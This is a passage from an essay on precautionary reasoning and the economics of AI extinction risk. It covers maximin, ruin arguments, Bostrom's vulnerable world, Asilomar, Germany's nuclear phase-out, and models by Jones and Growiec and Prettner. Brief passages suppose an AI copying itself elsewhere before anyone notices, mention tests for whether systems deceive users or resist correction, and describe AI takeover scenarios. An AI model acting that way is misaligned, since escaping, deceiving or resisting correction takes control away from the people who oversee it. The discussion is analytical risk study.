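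Applied to AI, the strong principle forbids companies to build more capable systems, because nobody has shown that such systems are safe, but it also forbids holding back, because nobody has shown that a world without them will get through the next pandemic. Defenders of the threshold argument therefore need a narrower rule that applies only to certain harms. The philosopher Rupert Read, in *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, argues that the usual criticisms of precaution don't apply when the possible harm is indefinitely bad. Limiting precaution to such harms removes most of Sunstein's conflicts. People die when a drug regulator is slow, for example, but the country can speed up its approvals afterwards. Conflicts remain where every option might end in ruin.

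### When choosing the least bad worst case makes sense

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed one such narrower rule in "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006). He asks when it is sensible to follow maximin, which compares options only by their worst outcomes. Suppose option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot, while option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. You might choose A if you knew it almost never led to a shooting, but you would be foolish to choose it if you had no idea of the odds.

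Gardiner took most of his conditions from John Rawls, who had used maximin to choose principles of justice. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets them out, maximin is reasonable when:

- nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes;
- the people choosing care relatively little for gains above what the safe option guarantees;
- the other options have unacceptable outcomes;
- the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

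Advanced AI comes fairly close to meeting the condition about probabilities. The forecasts Véliz compared were far apart, although the forecasters were answering different questions. In a later paper, *‘We simply do not know’*, Sunstein calls a case like this bounded uncertainty, in which people can name a range but cannot say where in it the truth lies. He doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing among 10, 20, 40 and 60 per cent as the chance that AI will do horrific harm in the next 50 years. Milton Friedman and other economists have denied that such uncertainty exists, arguing that people's choices reveal the probabilities they have in mind. Sunstein replies that his Labradors also make choices about cars and strangers, and that nobody would conclude that the dogs never face real uncertainty.

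It is not obvious why missing probabilities should matter so much. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends the precautionary principle on different grounds, arguing that people may reasonably give extra weight to bad outcomes even when they know the odds. This fits AI better, because few people who fear a risk of around 5 per cent would relax on learning that it was exactly 5 per cent.

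Maximin compares the worst case of going ahead with the worst case of holding back, and both are terrible. Going ahead might lead to human extinction, which is plainly unacceptable. But if we hold back, a laboratory might release an engineered virus that advanced AI could have stopped, or a dictator might build the AI that everyone else had given up. If the worst case on both sides is extinction, maximin gives no reason to prefer either option. A defender of precaution then has to say which disaster is more likely, which requires the probabilities that maximin was supposed to do without.

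The most disputed condition is the one about gains. Gardiner thought climate policy satisfied it because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. *‘We simply do not know’* rejects this even for the climate, arguing that much more expensive energy would cause poverty and unemployment. It adds that eliminating the worst cases of AI would forfeit "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". A model by Bostrom weighs the lives advanced AI could save against its risks. If AI would save many lives, the condition fails, because someone with an incurable disease cares a great deal about what AI might add to a world without it.

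One way to save the condition is to interpret it, as the economist Jonathan Aldred does, to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. This reading justifies precaution against extinction, but taken strictly it would require people to give up any benefit to remove the slightest chance of extinction, which nobody does in daily life or when voting.

It is better to ask for a shorter and narrower precaution, which comes closer to meeting Gardiner's condition. A permanent ban on advanced AI would give up all its benefits, while a two-year delay would give up two years of them. That loss could still mean a great many deaths, but most of the gains would arrive eventually.

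Another decision rule, minimax regret, takes forgone gains into account from the start. Regret is how much better off you would have been had you chosen differently, and the rule picks the option with the smallest worst-case regret. Suppose that building AI now is worth 100 if it goes well and minus 1,000 if it goes badly, while holding back is worth 0 either way. The worst-case regret is 1,000 for building and 100 for holding back, so the rule favours holding back. It would favour building only if the possible gain were larger than the possible loss. This is more reasonable than ignoring the gains, but the rule gives the same answer whether the chance of disaster is one in two or one in a trillion.

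That is why Gardiner insists that the threats be realistic. AI seems to meet this condition, since even the lower of the two forecasts that Véliz compared, 0.38 per cent, is about one chance in 260, and people would usually give a threat they considered fanciful much lower odds. But forecasters can be wrong about what is realistic, and a forecast alone doesn't show that it is based on evidence.

### Ruin and repetition

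A different argument for precaution is that a small risk of ruin becomes a large one when it is taken repeatedly. Suppose a bet has a 99 per cent chance of doubling your money and a 1 per cent chance of leaving you with nothing. On average, a stake of $100 returns $198, so a single bet looks excellent. But if you stake everything you have 100 times in a row, you keep your money only if you win every time. The chance of that is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent, which leaves about a 63 per cent chance of ruin.

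If each of *n* independent exposures carries a probability *p* of ruin, the chance of ruin at some point is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At 0.1 per cent each time, the chance is 9.5 per cent after 100 exposures and 63 per cent after 1,000. Any constant risk of ruin, however small, makes ruin almost certain if people take it often enough. Averages hide this because they include a few gamblers who never lost and became extremely rich.

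In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) use the mathematics of ruin to defend a strong rule for a limited set of cases. Under this rule, nobody should take an action suspected of risking severe global harm to health or the environment without near-certainty that it is safe, and the burden of proof falls on those who propose it. They apply the rule to genetically modified crops, which they think put the whole world at risk, but not in the same way to nuclear energy, because its possible harm is comparatively limited and better understood.

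The distinction matters because the same odds can have very different consequences. If 1,000 mountaineers each take a 1 per cent risk of death on separate mountains, about ten will die and the rest can learn from the accidents. If they all climb on one rope, they face the kind of risk that ruin arguments address, a 1 per cent chance that everyone dies.

Failures in advanced AI could spread further and be harder to undo than failures in most inventions. A company can run millions of copies of one model, all with the same faults. Software also crosses borders faster than any machine or chemical. A carmaker can recall cars with bad brakes, but an AI system working against its makers might copy itself elsewhere before anyone noticed.

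It is harder to say whether building AI involves repeated exposure. Companies release more capable systems every few months, and if each had its own 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the 63 per cent figure would apply to the first hundred. But much of the uncertainty about AI is shared between systems. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that current training methods produce systems that will eventually turn on people. A hundred systems trained by those methods then carry a total risk of about 1 per cent, because the methods are dangerous either for all of them or for none.

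The total risk also depends on whether the risk per system rises or falls. Starting from a 1 per cent risk for the first system, if developers learned enough from each system to halve the risk of the next, the chance of ruin would stay below 2 per cent, however many systems they built. If growing capability instead doubled the risk each time, the chance of ruin would pass 80 per cent with the seventh system. The strength of the ruin argument therefore depends on whether AI systems become more capable faster than people learn to make them safe.

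The ruin argument also applies to waiting. If nuclear war and engineered diseases together carry a 0.1 per cent chance of ruin each year, repeated exposure over a century without advanced AI raises the chance to 9.5 per cent. Anyone who demands near-certainty of safety would have to reject waiting too. The argument can support going slowly while the risk from each new system comes down, but it can support waiting indefinitely only if the world is safe in the meantime.

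Sunstein also has doubts about the cases people have chosen. He remarks in *'We simply do not know'* that the old examples of genetically modified crops and nuclear power now "look badly out of date". Farmers have planted modified crops on a vast scale without a global disaster. This does not refute the argument, since a very small yearly risk would look the same so far. But because the rule treated those crops as a threat to the whole world, people should be careful about which technology they apply it to next.

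### Could progress itself be the danger?

Bostrom's paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) extends the idea of repeated exposure to cover all technology. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a response to the paper, describes a white ball as a technology that greatly increases human welfare and a black ball as one that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has drawn many white balls and no black one so far, and it cannot put a ball back.

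Bostrom's hypothesis, as quoted in the forum summary *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for more than a decade. This threshold is lower than existential catastrophe, since the survivors might rebuild.

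In the default condition, as *Civilizational Vulnerabilities* sets out, states cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that almost everyone condemns. World government is also weak, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy everything if they could.

Building an atomic bomb requires rare materials and a large industrial effort, but nobody could have known that before doing the physics. In his main thought experiment, "easy nukes", Bostrom imagines that it had turned out to be as simple as sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. A government could hardly have banned glass, metal and electricity, and some of the people who wanted to destroy a city would have done it.

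He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but says that if it is true, a stable world would need much stronger policing and global governance. Many readers find that prospect as alarming as the danger it is meant to prevent. A government able to watch everyone all the time could also prevent anyone from ever removing it, and humanity might permanently lose its prospects as a result. Ball's worry about locking in a bad arrangement applies here on a global scale.

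The urn analogy also applies to all new technologies, not only AI. If any of them might be the black ball, people should be wary of physics and biology too, and the threshold argument's initial optimism about ordinary progress looks mistaken. Anyone who treats AI as an exception has to explain how it changes the chance of drawing a black ball.

Nielsen's version of the black ball is a "recipe for ruin", a simple, cheap recipe that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows such a recipe today. He thinks people will probably discover one if science continues under present institutions, and that superintelligence would greatly speed up its discovery. If superintelligence were not approaching, he would probably leave the problem to future generations, because people have been surprisingly good at dealing with the dangers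 they create.

If recipes for ruin are the danger, making AI obedient would not be enough. An obedient superintelligence working for Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that looked for ways to kill nearly everyone, could be as dangerous as one with aims of its own. Nielsen thinks the basic issue is how much power the system gives to anyone, including its user and itself.

Nielsen's best argument for expecting such recipes to exist is that similar possibilities have existed in nature before without being obvious. The Hiroshima bomb worked by bringing together two inert lumps of material, each small enough for one person to carry. Anyone ignorant of nuclear physics would find it absurd that this could destroy a city. Admiral William Leahy, the wartime chief of staff, had taught physics and chemistry and knew explosives well, yet he was sure the bomb would never go off. Recent work in biology also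 hints that such recipes exist. Researchers accidentally made mousepox far more lethal, and later work produced a version that killed even vaccinated mice.

These examples show that nature can hold nasty surprises, but not that it holds one that is cheap to produce and impossible to defend against. Nielsen adopts that as a premise without claiming to have shown it, and says that readers who can't accept it even for the sake of argument will find little of interest in the essay. He suspects that the disagreement comes from people's training, which gives physicists and chemists, but few economists, a feeling for how much potential lies hidden in matter. If so, an economist could reply that physicists have little feeling for how people respond to a danger they see coming.

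Nielsen himself gives the best evidence for that reply. Over the past four centuries, individuals gained enormous power, yet violence between people gradually fell. Police, laws, treaties and shared standards of behaviour grew faster than the means of destruction. The order of discovery also matters. A virus that would devastate one population does nothing to one that is already immune, so AI that produced the vaccine first would have made the world safer. But Nielsen also describes what he calls dominant recipes, which would beat any plausible defence. His examples include easily made machines that copy themselves without limit and an easy way to make a large black hole on Earth. He considers the second implausible, but not the first.

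Nielsen's conclusion is milder than Bostrom's. He argues for "coceleration", or speeding up safety along with capability. He particularly wants institutions to supply the kinds of safety that companies have no short-term reason to sell. Car makers long opposed seat-belt laws, for example, and nobody can make much money by protecting everyone at once from a pathogen that does not exist yet. Cowen could accept a fair amount of this, since it would add safety to progress rather than stop it. But Nielsen also insists that civilisation must always supply enough safety for the power of its technologies, a condition Cowen does not set.

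### How much evidence a threat needs

Critics of all these arguments point out that a tiny probability of a vast enough harm could justify almost anything. Suppose that extinction would prevent a thousand trillion future lives. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction is then an expected loss of a million lives, and a government might ruin a whole industry to remove it. Anyone who can tell a story about the end of the world could dictate policy. Such stories are unlimited and can support opposite policies, because people can imagine extinction resulting from a ban on AI as well as from AI itself.

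Defenders of precaution usually reply that a threat must reach a minimum level of plausibility before it justifies precaution. Hopster, a philosopher who writes about climate policy, notes that several of them include this requirement in different forms. Henry Shue calls it an "anti-paranoia requirement", Gardiner restricts his principle to realistic outcomes, and Carter and Peterson borrow the legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles.

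The requirement is in some tension with Gardiner's condition that nobody has reliable probabilities, because it is unclear how anyone could know that a threat is likely enough without knowing how likely it is. The philosopher David Resnik answers that plausibility is different from probability. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks scientists should ask whether a hypothesis is coherent and precise, whether it explains anything, and whether it resembles things that have happened before. The sudden eruption of an extinct volcano passes this test even if nobody can estimate its probability, but a curse does not.

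When Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, they could name the material and explain the chain reaction. Nielsen points out that nobody can explain in similar detail how a superintelligent system could cause extinction, because any route that people can describe in detail can be found without superhuman intelligence. Responsible people are also reluctant to publish detailed routes. Both points are correct, and they explain why good evidence might be missing even if the danger were real. But people could make the same points if there were no danger, so they cannot replace evidence.

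People can still look for indirect evidence. They can test whether present systems deceive their users or resist correction, and whether these tendencies grow or shrink in more capable systems. They can measure how much a system helps a novice with dangerous biology. None of these results would prove that a later system will cause a catastrophe, but they would distinguish AI risk from a danger with no evidence behind it, such as a volcano's curse.

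Sunstein suggests matching the strength of the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. On this approach, a few worrying test results could support a duty to test and report, which is a light burden, long before they could support a halt to development. The approach also greatly weakens the objection about tiny probabilities, because a far-fetched scenario would justify a small amount of research at most.

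If a danger gives no warning until it is too late to act, someone who waits for strong evidence of it will never act. *‘We simply do not know’* accepts this in its conclusion. Although Sunstein criticises maximin, he thinks it reasonable to take strong protective measures against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability when waiting to learn would be imprudent, and he includes AI among the examples.

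### Gene splicing and nuclear power

Decision rules may also be the wrong way to define precaution. *There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, argues that no single rule or formula captures it, and that a handful of practices from navigation do better together. Ships' crews slow down in fog, post a lookout and speed up again when the fog clears, rather than choosing the option with the best worst case. Two cases show what happens with and without a plan for speeding up again.

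In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a relative of the bacteria that live in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he put the experiment off. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments, including those that gave bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics.

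The letter also called for a meeting, and in February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, gathered at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its estimated danger. Riskier experiments needed better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and a few experiments stayed off limits. The US National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into formal guidelines in 1976. The agency began to relax the guidelines within a few years, as tests suggested the bacteria were much less dangerous than people had feared. Scientists had made human insulin in bacteria by 1978, and patients could buy it from 1982.

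The general moratorium lasted about seven months. Nothing terrible happened, but that does not prove the moratorium was necessary or unnecessary. It came close to meeting Gardiner's conditions, because nobody could estimate the odds, biologists could describe how the harm would come about, and the pause delayed the benefits only slightly. The pause also gave researchers a reason to find out whether the danger was real.

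Germany took a different kind of precaution after the 2011 accident at Fukushima, Japan. It immediately closed almost half of its nuclear plants and decided to close the rest by 2022. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, found that coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They put the cost at about $12 billion a year, over 70 per cent of it from deaths caused by air pollution. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes their estimate of 1,100 extra deaths a year. These figures imply that they valued each life at a little under $8 million.

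In the published version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) give a lower estimate of the cost, €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths. They conclude that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the phase-out worthwhile. The cost arose because coal replaced the reactors. It would have been much lower in a country with enough wind and solar power ready, but Germany had to choose between the power stations it had.

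Germany's nuclear phase-out fails most of Gardiner's tests. Engineers had decades of data on reactor accidents, the electricity mattered a great deal, and even a severe accident would have left most of Europe habitable. Germans feared a dramatic accident and accepted a larger number of deaths from air pollution, which nobody could trace to a particular power plant. Advanced AI is different if it might cause human extinction, but the German case shows why it is important to ask what people will use or build instead, and what they will go without.

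The two precautions also differed in how they could end. Berg and his colleagues had called for a meeting from the start, and the rules they produced became looser or stricter as evidence came in. The German law set dates for closing reactors but didn't specify any finding that would reopen the question. When Russia cut off most of its gas supply to Germany in 2022, the German government kept the last three plants running for only a few extra months.

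An exception for AI would therefore need to name the activity it covers, such as training systems above some level of capability, rather than AI in general. Someone would have to weigh the harm of the pause itself and fund the research that could end it. Most importantly, the exception would need a condition for ending the pause. Near-certainty of safety, the standard Taleb and colleagues propose, would not work because no experiment could establish it, so the pause would amount to a ban.

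The restriction could end when systems pass agreed tests, or on a set date unless those who want to keep it can justify it afresh. Tests are better if people know what to measure, but with AI they often don't. An expiry date at least keeps a temporary measure from becoming permanent just because nobody wants to take responsibility for removing it. But the restriction may then expire before people know what to measure.

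Gene splicing was also an easier case than AI in two ways. First, the early work was done in a fairly small number of laboratories, many of which depended on public grants, so scientists could restrain each other and a funding agency could enforce the rules. Companies did not yet have much money at stake. Second, biologists could test the danger on weakened bacteria and a few mice, and had good reason to think the results would hold elsewhere. AI developers can test today's systems, but a system that people can still correct may behave quite differently from one they can't.

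## Charles Jones's model: how much extinction risk growth can justify

One of Gardiner's conditions for precaution was that people care relatively little about the gains they would give up. Economists routinely estimate how much people care about extra income and about staying alive. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth, uses such estimates to work out how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. An economics journal published the paper in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*. Jones asks only which choice gives the highest expected welfare, and he still arrives at a threshold without relying on any principle of precaution.

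### When to switch AI off

Jones imagines an AI system that people can run for as long as they like and then switch off. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a yearly rate g, and each year everyone dies with probability δ. Running it for T years multiplies consumption by e<sup>gT</sup>, and humanity survives with probability e<sup>−δT</sup>. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, after which the survivors consume the same amount every year for ever.

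He also needs a dollar value for a year of life. American regulators typically value a life at about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that comes to $250,000 a year. Average consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. Jones calls this ratio v(c), where c is consumption. It rises as people get richer, since they have more to lose by dying and gain less from another dollar.

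Running the AI for one more year raises consumption by the fraction g in every later year. It also brings a probability δ of losing all those years, each of which is worth v(c) times a year's consumption. The number of people and the rate at which they discount the future affect both sides equally, so they cancel out. In symbols, expected welfare is proportional to e<sup>−δT</sup>u(c), where u(c) is the welfare, or utility, that a person gets from consuming c. It stops rising when δu(c) = g·c·u′(c), where u′(c) is the extra utility from a little more consumption. Since v(c) is defined as u(c) divided by c·u′(c), people should switch the AI off at the level of consumption c* where

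v(c*) = g/δ.

If AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year, five times the long-run American rate, and carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, g/δ is 10. People should then keep using AI until the value of a year of life has risen from six years of consumption to ten. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called risk aversion, γ (gamma).

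When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. If today's consumption counts as 1, v(c) equals 6 plus the natural logarithm of c. It reaches 10 when consumption has grown by a factor of e<sup>4</sup>, or about 55, which takes 40 years. With an extinction risk of 1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving those 40 years is about 67 per cent. So people with these preferences should accept a one in three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer.

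When γ is 2, v(c) equals 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57 per cent. In that case, people should run the AI for four and a half years and accept a total risk of 4 per cent.

If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so people should never switch the AI on, whatever their risk aversion. The cutoff is a yearly risk of 10/6, or about 1.7 per cent, where g/δ equals 6. AI is worth running for at least a while only below that level.

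If utility is logarithmic and the yearly risk is only 0.1 per cent, the model implies, strangely, that people should run the AI for 940 years, by which time the total risk would have reached 61 per cent. With γ at 2, the total risk never exceeds about 5.5 per cent, however small the yearly risk is, because people soon have little to gain from further growth.

### A single gamble that nobody can undo

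The stopping rule assumes that people can switch AI off when they choose, which is exactly what defenders of the threshold argument doubt. Jones's richer model fits their worry better. In it, people either adopt AI permanently, with a single immediate chance δ that it kills everyone, or do without it for ever. If they do without it, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year, as if life expectancy were 100. Jones then calculates the highest risk at which adopting AI is still worthwhile:

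| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The infinite consumption in the table represents a singularity, a point at which AI speeds up growth without limit. Someone with γ at 2 would refuse infinite wealth if the chance of extinction were 8 per cent, because their utility is bounded. No amount of consumption can lift it above a ceiling. With γ at 2, yearly utility is 7 − 1/c. It is 6 today and would be 7 with infinite consumption, so unlimited wealth would add only a seventh of the maximum.

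If the economy would otherwise stand still, that gain would justify a one in seven risk. But ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year would eventually deliver most of that gain. Once Jones discounts future years, ordinary growth is worth half as much as instant infinite wealth, which cuts the acceptable risk to one in fourteen, or 7.1 per cent. Growth of 10 per cent a year takes people towards the ceiling quickly but not instantly, so it justifies a slightly smaller risk.

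When γ is 1 or lower, there is no ceiling on utility, and people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and says much of the economics literature uses values of γ above 1 for this kind of reason.

The ceiling on utility per year doesn't limit the value of longer lives, because they add more years. Halving the death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent doubles life expectancy to 200 years. Jones also discounts the future by 1 per cent a year, so the total weight on future years rises from 50 (1/0.02) to about 67 (1/0.015). That increase of a third would justify a 25 per cent risk of extinction even if nobody got any richer. Faster growth accounts for the rest of the 29 per cent.

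Caring more about the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, if Jones lowers the discount rate so that future years count for much more, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent when AI leaves mortality unchanged, but rises from about 30 to 91 per cent when AI halves mortality. Few people who care about future generations would accept a 91 per cent risk of extinction. The number is so high because the model compares AI with a world in which the death rate never improves. In reality, medicine would keep advancing without AI, and people could adopt AI later. Analysing later adoption requires a model of delay such as Bostrom's.

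### What this means for the threshold argument

Jones's formula supports putting growth first for most technologies and taking precautions with some kinds of AI, without any change in values. The steam engine raised growth and had practically no chance of killing everyone. With the extinction risk δ at zero, g/δ is infinite and the formula favors continued development. For AI, it favors precaution if δ is large enough.

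The model also justifies precaution against smaller risks than a follower of *Stubborn Attachments* might think. Measured by output, a five-year halt to all growth is worthwhile only if it removes an extinction risk of at least about 9 per cent. But with γ at 2, a 9 per cent cut in today's consumption lowers utility by less than 2 per cent, and the loss would shrink as people grew richer. Measured by utility, a halt that removed a 2 per cent risk would therefore be worthwhile.

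Growth lowers the threshold by making people richer. With γ at 2 and AI-driven growth of 10 per cent, Americans at today's average consumption should refuse a yearly risk above 1.7 per cent. That limit rises to 4 per cent for people with half as much to spend and falls to about 0.8 per cent for people with twice as much. So the better growth-first policies have worked, the more careful people should be with a technology that might kill them.

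This raises the question of who should decide. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones suggests that poorer countries may be more willing than the United States to risk losing control of AI. He also says that the entrepreneurs building AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. But extinction would also kill people who had not accepted the risk. If a poor country went ahead at a yearly risk of 3 per cent, it would expose richer countries to a gamble they should refuse. If the richer countries enforced a ban, they would prevent the poor country from taking a risk that it should accept.

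Jones suspects that fast growth and extinction risk go together, because an AI system able to transform science might also escape control. If so, the most capable systems may not be the ones most worth the risk. A system that doubled both growth and the yearly risk, for example, would leave g/δ unchanged. With bounded utility, going from 10 per cent growth to infinite consumption raises the acceptable one-time risk only from 4.9 to 7.1 per cent, so fabulous wealth would justify little more risk than very fast growth. The possibility that AI will cure diseases is a stronger argument for accepting risk.

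### What the model leaves out

Jones describes his yearly risks of 1 and 2 per cent as "completely made up". In his model, people should run AI for 40 years if the risk is 1 per cent and never if it is 2 per cent, so nobody can use the stopping rule to decide what to do now. The one-time cutoffs are more useful, because people can compare them with their own estimates of the risk. But the cutoffs still depend heavily on γ and on how much AI would lengthen lives.

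The model also treats the risk as fixed, although safety research might reduce it. Jones acknowledges this and says it may be best to wait until the risk stops falling and then apply calculations like his. Another gap is that the stopping rule assumes the economy stops growing when the AI is off. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, adds ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year, and the results favour precaution. In one case the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15, and in another it becomes best not to run it at all.

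In the model, extinction is only as bad as the sum of individual deaths. A 10 per cent chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, because each person faces the same risk either way. Many people think extinction is worse, since survivors of a partial disaster could rebuild and have children. Jones accepts that this view could justify lower cutoffs. The blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* changes the model so that each additional person adds less to social welfare than the one before, which lowers the acceptable risk from about 30 to 8 per cent. This only partly captures the intuition, because it makes a larger population less valuable rather than treating the end of humanity as a separate loss.

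AI could also lead to outcomes other than wealth or extinction. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) objects that consumption, utility and survival leave out much of what would make life good once machines can do most work. People might live comfortably but have no say over their future. The threshold argument treats that as a catastrophe if it is permanent, but Jones's model would count it as a success. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticizes such work from the other side, for taking for granted that a misaligned superintelligence, one with goals that conflict with people's, would harm them. This is less of a problem for the model, because anyone who doubts the assumption can use a lower δ.

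### A much stricter answer

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026, revised in April) asks the same question as Jones but allows the danger to arrive late. P(doom) is common shorthand for the probability that AI causes human extinction or something similar. The paper calculates it from four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives, that it takes over the important decisions, that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start, and that, if they don't, they turn out later to be wrong when nobody can correct them. If each is one half, p(doom) is 19 per cent.

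They label that case "radically agnostic", but it is closer to Alexander's rule for bloxors than to Cowen's agnosticism. Splitting the takeover into two stages, each with probability one half, would halve the answer even though no one had learned anything new.

Growiec and Prettner describe several ways an AI takeover could end badly. The AI might be directed at something other than people and use up the energy people need. It might pursue a measure of human welfare that omits something essential, such as fresh water, or one so broad that it includes a lethal new drug. The side effects of rapid growth might build up until they became deadly. The AI might also stop working after people had forgotten how to manage without it.

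They expect explosive growth only if AI takes over, because slow human managers and officials would otherwise hold the economy back. This is a stronger version of Jones's suspicion that wealth and danger go together, since the takeover would bring both. It is also an assumption about how economies work, and someone could reject it while accepting that AI might raise growth to Jones's 10 per cent.

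In the main example, γ is 1.5, people discount the future by 3 per cent a year, and a successful takeover raises growth from 1.75 to 30 per cent. A planner acting for humanity should accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 per cent. If extinction were certain but delayed, the planner should go ahead only if the delay were at least 196 years. If the yearly danger rose with the logarithm of consumption, the planner should never go ahead. The acceptable immediate risk rises to 45 per cent with logarithmic utility and falls to about one in 87,000 when γ is 2.

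These results confirm Jones's main finding, that the answer depends on whether utility has a ceiling, but not his numbers, since he would accept a risk of several per cent with γ at 2. Most of the difference comes from the value placed on a year of life. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a minimum level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. For someone who spends $47,000 a year, the minimum would be a dollar a year. A year of life would then be worth about 430 years of consumption, or $20 million, which is twice what American regulators pay to save a whole life.

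Replacing 430 with Jones's figure of 6, and keeping everything else in their example the same, raises the acceptable immediate risk from 0.28 per cent to about 16 per cent. So their paper gives little support to the claim that AI must be almost perfectly safe. But it usefully adds to Jones's work by showing that a planner who would accept a single gamble should be much more wary of a danger that grows with the economy.

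Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much people should be willing to pay for safety, using logarithmic utility because it is the less cautious assumption. To remove a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction, people should give up 87.5 per cent of their consumption every year for ever. Consumption growing at 30 per cent a year increases eightfold in about seven years, so giving up that much would leave people permanently about seven years behind where they would otherwise have been. Even if the risks were only a 1 per cent chance of misalignment and a 1 per cent chance that AI later proves impossible to correct, people should give up at least 10 per cent.

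### How much to spend on safety

Willingness to pay sets an upper limit on sensible spending, but people should pay only if the money would reduce the risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) therefore accounts for how effective the spending would be. He assumes that companies will develop AI and asks only what share of national income should go towards making it safer, so the paper is relevant even to someone who agrees with Cowen that nobody can stop AI.

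Jones starts with Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3 per cent. Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of a year's GDP as they avoided work and shops. He uses this to show that people will pay a lot to avoid a fairly small risk of death, without claiming that the amount was right. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than US GDP per person, which is about $85,000.

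In Jones's main example, AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones finds that people should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP on safety every year for the decade, even if they care nothing about future generations. This would lower the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent. He then ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, and the best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent, mostly those where the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

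These amounts look too high given Jones's own value of life. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000, but lowering the risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model seems to value a life at 180 ten-year periods of consumption instead of 180 years, which is ten times too much. If so, the best amount to spend is 15.8 per cent of GDP for a 10 per cent risk, and zero for a 1 per cent risk unless safety spending works considerably better than the example assumes.

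With this corrected, the case for spending is still strong at higher levels of risk. At 5 per cent, the corrected model supports spending about 8 per cent of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question, though they were not asked about the next ten years in particular. But the correction undermines Jones's remark, reported by Gilson (2026) in an article for Stanford's business school, that even a 1 per cent probability would justify economically large action. His recommended minimum, 1 per cent of American GDP, is more than $310 billion a year.

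The effectiveness of the spending is even less certain than the risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger. Jones assumes that each further dollar buys only slightly less safety than the one before, until spending becomes enormous. Some spending would be worthwhile even at a risk of 1 per cent if the first few billion dollars paid for cheap and important discoveries, but a great deal of money might achieve very little if researchers don't yet know what to work on.

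No company has much reason to spend the right amount on safety, because most of the people it would protect are not its customers. Jones told Gilson that AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. A company that slows down falls behind its rivals without removing the danger they pose. One remedy he suggests is to tax the specialised chips that AI companies use and spend the revenue on safety research.

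## Nick Bostrom's model: the cost of waiting for superintelligence

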